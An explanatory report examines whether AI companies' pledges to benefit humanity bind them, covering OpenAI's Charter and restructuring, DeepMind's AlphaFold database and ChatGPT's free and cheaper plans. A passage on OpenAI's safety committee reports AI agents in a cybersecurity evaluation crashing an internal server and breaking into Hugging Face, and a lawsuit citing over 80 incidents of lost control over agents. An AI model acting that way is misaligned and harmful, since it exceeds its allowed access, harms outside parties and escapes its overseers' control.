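# What pledges to benefit all of humanity require of AI developers in practice

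## What the pledges promise and how to tell whether they bind

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published pledges that their work will benefit humanity as a whole. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, includes the pledge in its mission statement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of its main competitors, have very similar pledges. Each pledge is only a sentence or two long, but it might govern detailed decisions that the companies make constantly, such as what to charge, which languages to train and test on, which countries to serve, and who gets the profits. A pledge can shape those decisions only if its wording covers them, and it can bind an unwilling company only if someone else has the power to enforce it.

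### The wording

OpenAI states its mission in its Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018 that was still on its website in mid-2026. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", it commits to using any influence it has over the deployment of AGI for everyone's benefit. It also promises not to help anyone use AI, including AGI, in ways that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its primary fiduciary duty, the duty to put another party's interests before one's own, is to humanity. The rest of the Charter covers technical leadership, cooperation and safety, including a promise to stop competing with a suitable rival that is close to building AGI and to assist it instead.

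OpenAI's promise not to enable harmful uses covers the AI it sells today, but its promise to spread the benefits covers only AGI. The Charter names nobody to decide when AGI has arrived, so OpenAI can maintain that the second promise does not yet apply. This could soon matter. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of watchdogs that follows OpenAI's restructuring, chief executive Sam Altman told an interviewer that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

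A second document, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), appeared on 26 April 2026 and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratization, Altman promises that OpenAI will resist the concentration of power in a few hands. He writes that key decisions about AI need democratic processes as well as wide access, but he names no process. Under universal prosperity, he wants to give everyone easy-to-use AI with a lot of computing power. He adds that governments "may need to consider new economic models" and that OpenAI needs to build a great deal of infrastructure to bring infrastructure costs down. These are his closest references to price or money, but they don't address what users would pay, and they leave new economic models to governments. Under adaptability, he expects OpenAI to change its positions as it learns, and promises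 openness about when, how and why its principles change. Five weeks later, OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with the same five principles as the guide to its work.

Anthropic's corporate purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Neither statement specifies a price, a language, a country or a sum of money to be paid to anyone. A company could cite either statement whether it gave its product away or sold it only to banks.

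OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission in its tax filings. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the wording year by year and found that the 2024 version replaces several sentences with one and no longer mentions safety. Gioino (2026), writing in Fortune, tied the removal to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. The restructuring closed in October 2025, but the 2024 wording could still be connected to it because the process began well before then. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office's investigation had lasted a year and a half. But the shorter sentence is taken from OpenAI's earlier Charter, with the definition of AGI left out. A tax filing also doesn't determine OpenAI's legal mission, which under its agreement with California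 is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

### Who can hold OpenAI to what

Before the restructuring, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a limited liability company. That business is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The board has wide discretion because, as Claims Journal (2026) points out, it decides how to weigh those interests. Delaware's statute lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue over the balance but gives the intended beneficiaries no such right. Anthropic is also a PBC, so the form alone gives humanity no legally enforceable claim on either company.

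OpenAI owes more than an ordinary PBC because its nonprofit held charitable assets, which state attorneys general supervise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the deal but agreed not to in exchange for concessions, of which Not For Private Gain counted 20. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from Delaware set out these concessions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that this right is not exclusive. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before approving a change.

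The California agreement is between the state's attorney general and OpenAI. Neither can end it alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit a ChatGPT user in Lagos too, but that user has no standing under the agreement and must rely on the attorney general, whom Californians elect.

This agreement mentions the Charter in only one sentence. The PBC "will publish" it, and a trailing clause describes it as the principles that the PBC "will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain reads the sentence as a requirement to adopt those principles. Yet the coalition's own compliance table marks OpenAI compliant because the Charter is still on the website, which shows only that OpenAI publishes it. Checking whether OpenAI follows the Charter would take evidence about its conduct. California could argue that it agreed not to object in reliance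 on OpenAI's representations, and that if OpenAI openly ignored the Charter, one of those representations might have been false. That argument is indirect, and the Charter's terms are loose enough to make disregard hard to prove. Even this argument wouldn't cover the 2026 principles, because Altman published them six months after the agreement.

Other duties are clearer. The verdicts below come from Not For Private Gain's point-by-point review of September 2026, in which advocates made their judgements from public information.

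| Duty under the restructuring agreements | Verdict of Not For Private Gain | Ground, or later event |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove PBC directors | Compliant | It still holds the special class of stock that carries the power |
| PBC publishes the Charter | Compliant | The Charter remains on OpenAI's website |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the PBC's certificate; incidents in 2026 cast doubt on practice |
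| PBC gives the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff who support oversight |
| Independent directors form a majority of the PBC's board | Potentially noncompliant | Only Altman is an employee, but several directors have business ties to OpenAI |
| A second director serves on the nonprofit's board alone | To be determined | The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 |
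| PBC publishes an annual report on its mission | To be determined | No report found by early December 2026 |

Outsiders could learn more from the annual report than from anything else in the agreement. The PBC must provide "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission", but the agreement doesn't specify measures, a format or a calendar date. If the year runs from the closing of the deal, the first report was due around late October 2026. OpenAI had published none when the coalition wrote in September, and searches of the web and news coverage up to early December found none, though OpenAI may have released one without attracting notice or may count the year differently. Not For Private Gain had asked for eight topics, among them how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", when its safety committee has intervened, how directors who serve on both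 boards handle the conflict, and whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI is free to leave out all of them, along with any figure on who has benefited so far, by country or by income.

### Four questions to ask of a pledge

Four questions separate a pledge that binds from one that decorates:

1. Does the pledge name an act, something a stranger could see the company do or fail to do?
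2. What triggers it: a date, an event, a threshold, or the company's own judgement?
3. Who can enforce it, apart from the company?
4. Did it change what the company did?

Documents can largely establish what a pledge requires, when, and who can insist on it. It is harder to tell whether the pledge changed anything, because that depends on what the company would have done without it.

A free service or a discount is weak evidence on its own that a pledge binds, because a company with the same product and no pledge would still want users, goodwill and friendly governments. Decisions in which the company gave up money or competitive position for no visible return are better evidence. It also helps to compare the company with rivals that have similar products and weaker pledges, and to look at what happened just after a company made or dropped a pledge.

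A test of whether a pledge binds should also set aside what the law already requires. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety statute, and with the European Union's code of practice for AI. According to Not For Private Gain, breaking this framework exposes the company to penalties under SB 53, so compliance is weak evidence that the mission influences the company. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is voluntary and in places stricter. Under it, OpenAI would stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. It also covers models that the company uses only internally. When OpenAI does something that only the voluntary framework requires, the pledge is a more plausible explanation.

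Even then the comparison stays uncertain, because companies rarely publish their deliberations and the rivals that might serve as a control group have pledges of their own. Caution can also serve a company's business interests. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In an essay two months later, described in the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If the company's own account is right, short-term profit did not dictate the pause. But in July OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and California announced an investigation in September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Fear of a lawsuit would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction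 as concern for humanity.

### The rule that directors consider only the mission

According to Not For Private Gain, the most important concession in the restructuring agreements is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. The agreements also give power to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which is to have, by contract, an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on these issues. The committee can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

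The rule barely specifies what directors must do. It governs what they may take into account, which nobody outside the boardroom can observe, and it does not settle which decision the mission favours. A director who wants an early release can reason that OpenAI will have no influence over AGI unless it stays ahead, and can quote the Charter's statement that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Staying ahead takes revenue, so directors can still consider money as a means to the mission, even though the rule excludes it as an end. The committee's power to halt a release is much more concrete, since people can see whether a model comes out.

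The trigger covers any safety or security issue related to OpenAI, but the company has not published how it decides what counts as one. The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show why that matters. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. These would ordinarily count as safety decisions, but the rule binds directors, and it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this in time.

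California can take a breach of the rule to court, but Bonta relied on other law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His complaint names both the Foundation and the PBC, and Xinhua reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance provisions. Neither Xinhua's report nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under the 2025 agreement. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public, and he calls its safety promises deceptive. He wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

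No court has tested any of this yet. If Bonta wins on deception, the law against misleading people could indirectly bind a company to its public statements, even where no agreement does. That law suits claims specific enough to be false, such as those about how closely staff supervise a test, but it is hard to see how anyone would prove that a promise to benefit all of humanity was false.

The evidence that the committee has changed anything comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and many others when the committee's request for more information before final review delayed a model. He said he had met no pushback. The models involved remain unknown, as do the dates, lengths and reasons for the delays.

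Most importantly, both delays could have come before the mission-only rule and had nothing to do with it, because the committee's authority dates from a board resolution of September 2024, more than a year before the restructuring. Management's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management could easily accept. Companies with no charitable mission also postpone products that might embarrass them or get them sued. The public evidence shows that the committee has used its power, but not whether the rule has had any effect.

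Critics doubt that the committee is independent enough to insist on an expensive delay. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, became the second, so nine of the eleven directors still have duties to both organizations. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published on the agreement's first anniversary, criticizes his appointment as "the bare minimum" and last-minute, though by its own account he joined about six weeks before the deadline. Not For Private Gain's complaint about resources seems stronger. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." He called the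 nonprofit a grantmaking organization, although its committee can halt a release.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly to these criticisms. It has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response to the lawsuit, which is that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said that it takes misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. In a statement to the Associated Press, it also listed the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Neither statement addresses the committee's membership or staff.

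## AlphaFold: giving away a database of protein structures

In July 2021 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, launched a public database of three-dimensional protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2, its best-known scientific system. Anyone can search or download the database free of charge. In 2022 the company tied the release to its mission, which it then worded as solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity". Few decisions that AI developers have justified this way are as easy to check, because the files are public and researchers have had five years to use them.

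### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap because DNA encodes it and DNA sequencing is routine, but finding the shape is slow and expensive. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, take them to a specialized facility, fire X-rays at them and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that a single structure costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Since the 1970s researchers have published about 130,000 distinct structures, while databases of protein sequences have grown to hundreds of millions of entries.

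AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, without an experiment. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms to find statistical patterns that show which amino acids are probably close together in the folded protein. It learned to do this from about 150,000 known structures, according to Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Much of that data was already a public good, because structural biologists have had to deposit their structures in the open Protein Data Bank since the 1990s in order to publish. In a blind prediction contest held every two years, winning teams rarely averaged above 40 out of 100 before 2018. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, about the score the judges considered equal to an experimental result.

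Each database entry contains the predicted position of each part of the protein, an interactive 3D view, and a confidence score (pLDDT) for every amino acid, which estimates how accurately AlphaFold has placed it. The score tracks real accuracy well on average, but Hill and Stein cite a comparison with around 100 experimental structures in which about 10% of the most confidently placed amino acids were meaningfully out of place. A biologist can use the score to decide which parts of a prediction to trust, but can't treat a high score as proof that the placement is correct.

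### How DeepMind decided to release it

After the 2020 contest, scientists called on DeepMind to open up its data and code, according to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). Fortune (2021) reported that the company had earlier discussed a less generous option, an interface through which academics, and possibly drug companies, could query AlphaFold. Free to Choose Network's *Demis Hassabis on Solving the Whole Problem at Once* (2026) describes how such services usually work, with a scientist requesting one protein and getting the result a few days later. At a team meeting in 2021, Hassabis calculated on his phone that DeepMind's computers, at ten seconds per protein, could fold all 200 million known proteins in about a year, and he suggested doing so.

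His figures imply that the computing cost little. Two billion seconds is about 63 years, so 63 machines could finish in a year. Ten seconds may be optimistic, since a prediction takes minutes or hours according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. At one minute each, the job would take about 380 machine-years, which is still affordable for Google. At an hour each, it would take nearly 23,000, and the decision would look much more generous.

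DeepMind's own account, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), says that the company consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity and human rights, and that an internal review committee endorsed the plan. DeepMind was cautious about misuse at first, but the experts persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, and many of them argued that free and widespread access would do the most good. DeepMind had also considered leaving low-confidence predictions out of the database, but biologists convinced it to keep them and label them clearly.

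The company wrote its account 14 months after a popular decision, so it had good reason to credit its principles. The low-confidence predictions are better evidence than the rest of the account because the consultation changed what the public received. The two stories are also compatible. Hassabis calculated that a complete database was feasible, and the committee dealt with whether and how to publish it.

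To host the database, DeepMind chose the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), the part of EMBL that already ran many of biology's public databases. DeepMind (2022) describes it as an intergovernmental organization funded by more than 20 member states. The database's open licence lets companies as well as universities copy and reuse the predictions if they credit the source. DeepMind also published AlphaFold 2's code, and soon added an online notebook where anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a predicted structure.

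According to Hill and Stein, the main exception was viral proteins, which DeepMind and EMBL left out for safety reasons. DeepMind could not enforce this precaution once the code was public. Other groups have since predicted the structures of viral proteins, and the AlphaFold Database itself now carries several of their collections, including one named the Viral AlphaFold Database.

### How large it is and who uses it

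The database grew to nearly its present size within a year. The 2021 and 2022 figures below come from Hill and Stein, the 2025 figure from EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, and the latest addition from Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 365,000 structures, including almost all human proteins |
| December 2021 | 560,000 more, covering most of Swiss-Prot, a curated list of biologically important proteins |
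| July 2022 | More than 200 million, nearly every catalogued protein |
| October 2025 | 241,070,489, after an update to match the current protein catalogue |
| March 2026 | 1.7 million complexes, each a pair of identical proteins joined together |

The 2025 update added about 66 million predictions and removed about 39 million for proteins no longer in the catalogue. EMBL-EBI kept 175 million without recomputing them. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI prepared the 2026 addition with the chipmaker NVIDIA and Seoul National University. Instruct-ERIC's *Millions of AI-Predicted Structures Added to AlphaFold Database* (2026) says the partners hope to double the database's size.

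By October 2025 more than three million people in over 190 countries had used the database, according to EMBL. A single visitor is enough to add a country to that total, and the figures do not show how use divides between rich and poor countries, or between people who viewed one page and people who used the database for years. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, counted 1.34 million visitors and more than 18,000 downloads of the whole archive.

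DeepMind could close a website or start charging for a service, but it can't recall thousands of complete copies already on other people's computers. Full copies favour well-equipped institutions, though. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the size of a bulk download as up to 23 terabytes, which would take about three weeks over a 100-megabit connection. But a small laboratory interested in one protein can look it up in seconds.

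### What it has done for research

AlphaFold added much more to what scientists knew about some proteins than others, and Hill and Stein used this difference as a natural experiment. They split 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot by whether anyone had determined the structure experimentally before July 2021. The proteins with an experimental structure, about 8% of Swiss-Prot, served as the control group because the predictions added little for them. Hill and Stein compared how the number of papers about each group changed between 2017 and 2024, leaving out papers that only reported a structure.

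Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and by 2024 papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. Both findings support a causal effect of AlphaFold. But because the estimate is relative, part of the rise could come from researchers switching from solved proteins to unsolved ones. The rise also started from a low base, since solved proteins had previously attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

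A second study, by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, analysed five million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. It compared scientists whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, and with scientists who build on other recent advances in the field. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher, but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab, where both authors work, says the lab kept full control of the methodology.

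Google DeepMind (2025) reports the first result by saying that researchers using AlphaFold 2 "see" an increase of over 40%. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who infer use from citations, are more careful. They warn that unobserved differences, such as a laboratory's resources, may explain both who adopts AlphaFold and who produces more. Hill and Stein's data give reason to take that warning seriously. The total number of experimental structures hardly changed after 2021, but it should have jumped if AlphaFold had raised most structural biologists' output by nearly half. Hill and Stein also cite research showing that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

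AlphaFold changed how experimenters work. Crystallographers often use a similar known structure as a starting model, and before 2021 that structure had to have been solved by experiment. By early 2024, when researchers used a starting model to solve a crystal structure with no close experimental relative, they began from an AlphaFold prediction over half the time. This saves work, though the first to benefit are people who already have crystals and access to an X-ray source.

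None of this measures anyone's health. The nearest evidence comes from early drug research, where scientists test whether candidate molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in such tests on the previously unsolved proteins. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies often don't publish their experiments, so they could have missed a modest effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but they found no increase for the researchers themselves. By March 2025 they had counted 267 clinical articles that cite AlphaFold's core papers directly, out of nearly 41,000 papers of all kinds.

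Five years is too short to judge the database's effect on medicine. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and a predicted structure doesn't speed up most of the later steps. There is good evidence that the database has helped millions of researchers, in the sense that they have used it, but no evidence yet that it has made millions of patients healthier.

### What a laboratory still needs

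A prediction is most useful to a group that already has a good question and the means to test an answer. Hill and Stein describe the case of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew of a protein on the egg that was essential for fertilization but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of a little-known sperm protein led the group to suspect that it joins with two others to form the egg protein's missing partner. The group had to run further experiments to confirm this.

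Experiments remain necessary partly because AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one default shape for each protein. Many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug, a metal or another protein, and a drug designer may need the altered shape. Some proteins are also hard to understand from a single chain. Labcompare describes a slime mould protein that looked disordered as a single chain, until a model of two chains showed them intertwining to form a stable fold.

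To discover a drug, a laboratory also has to know what the protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease. That takes work in cells and animals, and biologists had barely studied many of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted. Hill and Stein suggest that this is one reason basic research has increased while drug tests have not. A free structure therefore saves every laboratory one expensive step, but it is least helpful to those with the least money for the remaining steps.

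According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, DeepMind's advisers urged the company to give hands-on help to underfunded fields, and it formed a partnership with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. The initiative works on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, which mostly affect poor people and offer little commercial return. The partnership comes closer than the database's downloads to what a pledge to benefit everyone would seem to require, but DeepMind's account gives no budget or results for it.

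### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

DeepMind was less open with the next version. AlphaFold 3, which it developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs and announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein, so predicting these interactions is worth much more to a drug company than predicting a protein's shape alone. At first, outside scientists could use the model only through a web server, for non-commercial research. DeepMind described the model in the journal Nature without releasing the code.

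Ten scientists protested in a letter to Nature that the AlphaFold 3 paper failed to meet their field's standards of being "usable, scalable, and transparent". More than 1,000 people had signed by 28 May 2024, according to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific research, replied on social media that academics would be able to download the model within six months. In its article, the society complained that a post on X was not a binding agreement. DeepMind kept the promise in November 2024, when it released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and made the weights, the learned numbers the model needs to work, available for academic research. Drug companies still had no right to use the weights commercially, although independent groups have since built their own versions of the model.

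Isomorphic Labs is the obvious beneficiary of that limit. DeepMind spun it out in 2021 to discover drugs with AI, and The Decoder lists Novartis and Eli Lilly among its partners. About two years after its founding, Endpoints News' *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic and AI’s future* said it was secretive and had shared few details of its work. AlphaFold's open licence does not require Isomorphic to publish the models or drug candidates it develops.

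In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves were more than a year old. The Next Web reports that DeepMind is folding the work into a wider push around Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. The database and prediction server remain available. The break-up would have mattered more if access depended on DeepMind alone. John Moult, who co-founded the prediction contest, doubts it will do serious harm, because other people are now doing the same work.

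### Whether the mission explains the release

DeepMind could have released the database for ordinary business reasons. The computing was a one-off expense, EMBL-EBI hosts the results, and an extra download costs DeepMind almost nothing. A chatbot, by contrast, uses computing power for every reply. The release also brought prestige. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, and although the prize rewarded the system rather than the database, millions of users made the system's importance clear.

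DeepMind had at least considered letting drug companies query AlphaFold, and it could presumably have charged them. Scientific American reports that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free caused friction inside Google because it brought in little direct revenue. If so, some people at Google thought the company was giving up something valuable, which is the best evidence that the decision was not purely commercial. But the company probably gave up little. A static structure is rarely enough to start a drug programme, and academics who use the free structures to work out which proteins cause disease also find new targets for Isomorphic.

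AlphaFold 3 is the most useful comparison because the mission and the chief executive were the same, but the commercial value was higher. DeepMind restricted access to it, and widened access for academics only after a public protest. The mission was compatible with both decisions, and it would fail all four questions set out earlier for telling whether a pledge binds. Kohli's post promised a specific act by a deadline, so the thousand scientists who had protested could check whether he kept his word.

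The mission probably made DeepMind more willing to share when it had little to lose by sharing, and it may explain the neglected-disease partnership, which has no obvious commercial motive. But the mission's influence is hard to separate from the preferences of Hassabis, who thinks of himself first as a scientist. The two may soon be easier to tell apart, because he left the top job at DeepMind in August 2026 and still runs Isomorphic, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is listed first on DeepMind's account of how its principles shaped the release, and will have to decide how much of the company's next scientific breakthrough to give away.

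## Free and cheaper access to ChatGPT and its competitors

Unlike the AlphaFold database, a chatbot costs its owner more with every use, so a company that gives one away has to decide which model free users get, how much they can use it and who pays. OpenAI now makes these decisions for more than a billion people a week, and it presents many of them as ways of carrying out its mission.

### What free and paying users get

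OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) that free users would move to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, with no limit on text chats except safeguards against abuse. Subscribers to Plus, the standard $20 plan, got the larger Sol. The announcement opens with OpenAI's mission statement.

Luna was modestly less accurate than Sol on OpenAI's internal test of financial, medical and legal questions. Compared with the previous default model, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common from Luna and 68% less common from Sol. Luna therefore gave such answers almost a fifth more often than Sol.

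The free plan limits features that use more computing power than text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate caps on data analysis, uploads and image creation, and Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) adds voice, research and coding tools. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact numbers, so free users can't plan around them. The table compares the main plans in autumn 2026.

| Service | Free users | Paying users |
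|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-6 Luna with unlimited text; capped files, images and voice; ads in many countries | Go: the same model, higher caps, longer memory, and ads. Plus: GPT-6 Sol, higher caps still, no ads |
| Claude | Sonnet 5.5, with unpublished limits | Opus 5.5, with larger allowances |
| Gemini | Basic use | Google AI Pro: advanced models, image and video tools, 2 TB of storage |

Free users wait longer for new models, and usually get a smaller version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, but the free plan doesn't include it. Free users could try the much smaller GPT-6 Luna in the desktop app from 22 September, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude Opus 5.5*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* reports that they could use GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats from 8 October, five weeks after Astra's release. However, OpenAI's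 help page for the free tier still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

OpenAI's Charter promises to spread the benefits of AGI, but not of earlier systems. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes the company has reached AGI, and that Astra might be the model that did it. If both are true, the Charter's promise already covers Astra, which free users can't use.

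Anthropic's free users had a shorter wait in September. The company released Opus 5.5 to paying customers on 22 September, then released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and made it the free model the same day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) puts Sonnet only two points behind Opus on a test of professional work. Willison (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, called Sonnet a much more capable free offering than ChatGPT's, which was then still GPT-5.6 Luna. But Anthropic limits how much people can use Claude, so although free Claude would be better for someone with one hard question a day, someone who chats all day would do better with free ChatGPT.

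Paying subscribers don't get unlimited use of the best models either. OpenAI is combining their allowances for chats and longer work tasks, according to Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work*. Only quick "Instant" replies will not count toward the shared limit.

### What a free user costs and how ads cover it

OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of serving a free user, but its prices for software developers allow a rough estimate. Developers pay by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

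Suppose someone sends ten messages a day, or 300 a month. For each message, the model reads 2,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and writes 400. The month's 600,000 input tokens cost 6 cents, and the 120,000 output tokens cost another 6 cents. That is 12 cents a month, or about $1.44 a year. If all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users behaved this way, the total would be around $1.7 billion a year.

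The estimate could be too high, if OpenAI makes a profit on those prices, or too low, if it is selling below cost to compete with Anthropic, which matched them in October. Web searches, images, voice and long reasoning all cost extra. Still, the estimate suggests that a modest amount of advertising could cover the cost of an ordinary text user.

OpenAI began showing ads to adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Ads had reached 89 countries by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI was on course for $2.5 billion in booked ad revenue for the year. That figure is hard to reconcile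 with August's rate unless it includes advance commitments from advertisers.

OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. One $3 click would cover the cost of about two years of the text use in the example. Clicks probably sell for less in poor countries, where users have less to spend, so each click would cover less use there.

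Free users also give OpenAI their attention and data in exchange for access. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system chooses ads by the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI also trains its models on free accounts' conversations by default, as Engadget notes, although users can turn this off in the settings.

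When ads launched, free users could opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. Go subscribers could avoid ads only by upgrading to Plus, which costs five times as much in India. OpenAI promises to always offer a way to avoid ads, but doesn't promise that it will be affordable.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company's pursuit of advertising always supports its mission, a claim nobody could check. Its other advertising principles include promises to label ads, keep them separate from answers and never sell user data to advertisers. These promises are specific enough to support a deception claim if OpenAI broke them.

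### ChatGPT Go in India

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, or $4.40 at about ₹90 to the dollar. Plus cost ₹1,999 and Pro ₹19,900, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rolls Out Low-Cost ‘ChatGPT Go’ for Indian Users*. Go had ten times the free tier's limits on messages, images and uploads, but left out some premium tools, such as the video generator Sora.

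OpenAI also began accepting UPI, India's instant bank-payment system, for all its plans, as NDTV's *OpenAI Launches New 'ChatGPT Go' Plan In India, Check Prices, Features* reports. Many Indians pay by phone and have no credit card, so the new payment method may have mattered to them as much as the price.

Paid ChatGPT subscriptions in India more than doubled in Go's first month, according to OpenAI figures in India Today NE's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Go free for a year to Indian users*. OpenAI didn't say how many subscriptions it started with, and the increase doesn't show whether revenue rose or fell. The company lost ₹1,600 a month for each Plus subscriber who switched to Go, and it needed about four new Go subscribers to make up the difference.

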